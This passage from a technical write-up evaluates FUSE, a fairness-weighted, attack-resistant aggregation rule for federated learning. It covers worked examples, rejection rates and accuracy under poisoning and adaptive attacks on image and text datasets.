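4. It uses any remaining rejections on the clients with the largest unexplained share of squared length.
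5. It estimates the remaining clients' losses from their mixtures and the trusted class losses. It then divides the sum of their updates by the sum of max(1, estimated loss^q), which prevents high losses from making the step too long.

### A two-class example

Suppose the reference updates are (1, 0) for class 1 and (0, 1) for class 2. Class 1 has a loss of 1, class 2 is rarer and has a loss of 2, and q = 1. Three clients are honest and two are malicious, so f = 2.

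| Client | Update sent | Length | Total amount | Unexplained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, half of each class | (0.75, 0.75) | 1.06 | 1.5 | 0 |
| B, class 1 only | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 1 | 0 |
| C, class 2 only | (0, 2) | 2.00 | 2 | 0 |
| Malicious, A's update times five | (3.75, 3.75) | 5.30 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Malicious, honest mean reversed | (−0.58, −0.92) | 1.09 | 0 | 100% |

The median total is 1.5, so the cut-off is 3.75. FUSE rejects the enlarged copy because it is too large, and the reversed mean because no mixture fits it. It keeps C, whose update is long but fits class 2 exactly. Before the fairness scaling, the three honest updates have weights of 0.33, 0.22 and 0.44.

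A filter that drops the two longest updates would remove the enlarged copy and C but keep the reversed mean. The average would then be (0.39, −0.06), which slightly undoes progress on class 2. A test that requires the amounts to sum to 1 would also count against C, because the closest point to (0, 2) under that constraint is (0, 1), which leaves a quarter of the squared length unexplained.

Sun and colleagues measured this mismatch on identical honest MNIST updates. With fairness weights, the median unexplained share was 0.18 for non-negative mixtures and 1.08 for mixtures that had to sum to 1. They then added the sum-to-1 test to FUSE. Under Min-Max, an attack that shifts the honest mean as far as it can without standing out by distance, the altered version caught 56% of malicious updates and rejected 18% of honest ones, while the original caught almost all malicious updates and rejected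 almost no honest ones. But under sign flipping, the altered version caught 92% of malicious updates and the original only 58%.

FUSE can still reject an honest client because of the size of its total amount. In the ideal case this total equals F_i^q, so with q = 1 a client risks rejection when its loss is more than 2.5 times the median. With q = 2, the limit is 1.58 times. Sun and colleagues prove that, in a single round, the server keeps exactly the honest clients if f is correct and every attacker clearly fails one of the two tests. With q = 1, the theorem also requires every honest total to be within a factor of 1.58 of the honest median, so it does not cover the worst-served clients. They also give conditions under which the fairness objective falls in a round, but no convergence rate or error floor.

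### Who is rejected

The experiments used 100 honest clients, of whom ten took part in each round alongside four attackers. Sun and colleagues recorded how often each method rejected the 20% of honest updates with the highest loss. The table gives the percentage of these updates rejected over the first 300 rounds, averaged over seven attacks and five random seeds. AGNews contains news articles on four topics, and this version of EMNIST has 47 classes.

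| Dataset | H-nobs: high-loss honest | H-nobs: attackers | BOBA: high-loss honest | BOBA: attackers | FUSE: high-loss honest | FUSE: attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 35.0 | 63.3 | 0.3 | 27.1 | 0.2 | 98.7 |
| MNIST | 35.7 | 61.1 | 5.6 | 36.8 | 1.7 | 96.1 |
| EMNIST | 24.0 | 66.1 | 0.0 | 14.3 | 0.0 | 99.8 |
| AGNews | 22.2 | 68.6 | 0.0 | 29.7 | 9.7 | 85.7 |

Filtering by length removed 22.2% to 35.7% of the high-loss honest updates, except under its worst attack on MNIST, where it removed 91.7%. BOBA rejected few honest clients, but only because it rejected few clients of any kind. It was not designed for fairness-weighted updates, and Sun and colleagues ran it only on the network's last layer because the full version was too slow.

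On AGNews, FUSE failed completely to detect the "A Little Is Enough" attack, though its average doesn't show this. It caught no attackers and rejected 68% of the high-loss honest updates, whereas rejecting four out of ten honest clients at random would have removed 40%. FUSE lost only 3.7 points of accuracy because this attack did little damage.

Measuring only the first 300 rounds also favours FUSE, because honest clients' losses are closer together early in training. In those rounds, high-loss honest clients kept 99.8% of their fairness weight on CIFAR-10 and 98.5% on MNIST, compared with 95.2% and 94.3% over full runs.

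### Accuracy with and without attackers

The next table gives accuracy in per cent at the end of training. For each seed, Sun and colleagues took the lowest accuracy across the seven attacks, then averaged these values over seeds. The last two columns cover the 10% of clients with the lowest accuracy.

| Dataset | FUSE, no attackers | FUSE, worst attack | Best baseline, worst attack | FUSE, worst-served clients | Best baseline, worst-served clients |
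|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.25 | 73.88 | 43.81 (FLTrust) | 63.58 | 30.53 |
| MNIST | 93.83 | 92.42 | 88.52 (FLTrust) | 87.07 | 79.64 |
| EMNIST | 79.12 | 78.31 | 61.21 (FLTrust) | 70.00 | 50.22 |
| AGNews | 82.29 | 77.84 | 64.43 (Krum) | 63.75 | 48.20 |

Without attackers, FUSE was 0.3 points ahead of the best baseline on CIFAR-10 and between 1.2 and 2.6 points behind on the other datasets. The server set f to 0 in these runs, so it rejected no clients. When it allowed for four attackers, although there were still none, accuracy fell by 2.6 points on CIFAR-10, hardly changed on MNIST and rose by about a point on EMNIST. FUSE then rejected four of the ten honest clients in every round, and the clients with the highest losses, which fairness weighting is meant to help, kept only 53% to 79% of their weight.

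A rule that rejects only clients far from the median avoids most of this loss. With no attackers, it rejected 2.8% to 5.7% of honest updates. However, it caught only 71% to 79% of malicious updates, while rejecting a fixed number of clients caught 88% to 96%. Setting f too low reduces accuracy more than setting it too high. With f = 2 and four attackers, FUSE's worst score on MNIST fell from 92.35% to 81.91% in a test with one seed.

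The experiments show that FUSE keeps high-loss clients in the aggregate, but they don't show that fairness weighting helps those clients. In a single attack-free MNIST run with q = 0, the worst-served tenth of clients scored 92.13%, compared with 89.26% with q = 1. The weighting may have slowed training, since multiplying by typical losses of about 0.24 shortens every step. Honest clients also had fairly similar losses, so their fairness weights differed little. At one point in the CIFAR-10 training, the middle 80% of clients had losses between 0.81 and 1.18.

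### Attacks that fit a valid mixture

The server can learn from the trusted examples what each class looks like, but not how common it is among honest clients. An attacker can therefore send a false mixture that passes both tests. Suppose ten honest clients each have a total of 1, and four attackers send mixtures that fit perfectly, with totals just under 2.5 each. Honest updates never fit perfectly because of sampling noise, so the server's four rejections all fall on honest clients. The remaining six have a combined total of 6 and the attackers have almost 10, so the attackers contribute about 62.5% of the combined mixture.

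Sun and colleagues tested an adaptive attack of this kind on CIFAR-10. Between rounds 200 and 299, accuracy was 20.9% with the attack and 54.1% without it. By the end of training, the figures were 65.6% and 82.4%. The 65.6% is below FUSE's worst score in the main comparison but above the baselines' scores there. Three other versions of the attack did more damage in the first 300 rounds, with accuracy as low as 12.7%, but Sun and colleagues report no results for them over full-length training. Attackers that exactly copied a high-loss honest client lowered accuracy by only one or two points.

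A simpler attack did more lasting harm. On the three image datasets, FUSE examines only the network's last layer, which for CIFAR-10 means 5,130 of about 11.2 million parameters. The attackers sent honest values for that layer and reversed, enlarged values for all the other layers, and training collapsed on all three datasets. Training also collapsed on CIFAR-10 with a version of FUSE that examined every parameter. On that dataset, the reference updates explained 85% to 92% of the honest updates' squared length in the last layer, but only 5% to 25% across the whole network.

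### When a class looks different at different clients

FUSE, like BOBA, assumes that each class looks the same at every client. If a class looks different at some clients, an honest update might not fit any mixture of the server's references. Sun and colleagues tested such differences on CIFAR-10 by altering each client's images in its own way, with colour and lighting changes, rotations or image corruptions, while the server kept unaltered examples.

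The changes lowered accuracy for every method, but FUSE's worst score under attack stayed within one point of its score without attackers. With moderately severe corruption, it scored 51.03% under the worst attack and 51.75% without attackers. FUSE wrongly rejected only 1.4% to 2.0% of honest updates, and high-loss clients kept at least 98.5% of their weight. These runs lasted only 300 rounds, and the theory does not cover them. The differences between clients were also artificial, as is common in this field. Of the 121 papers on fairness in federated learning that Taik and colleagues reviewed, fewer than 10% tested their methods on data from their intended domain.

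The mixture model also becomes less accurate when clients take several local steps. On MNIST, FUSE caught 88% of malicious updates with one local step and 79% with five, although the server computed its references with the same number of steps as the clients. The gap between attack-free accuracy and accuracy under the worst attack grew from 1.6 to 4.6 percentage points.
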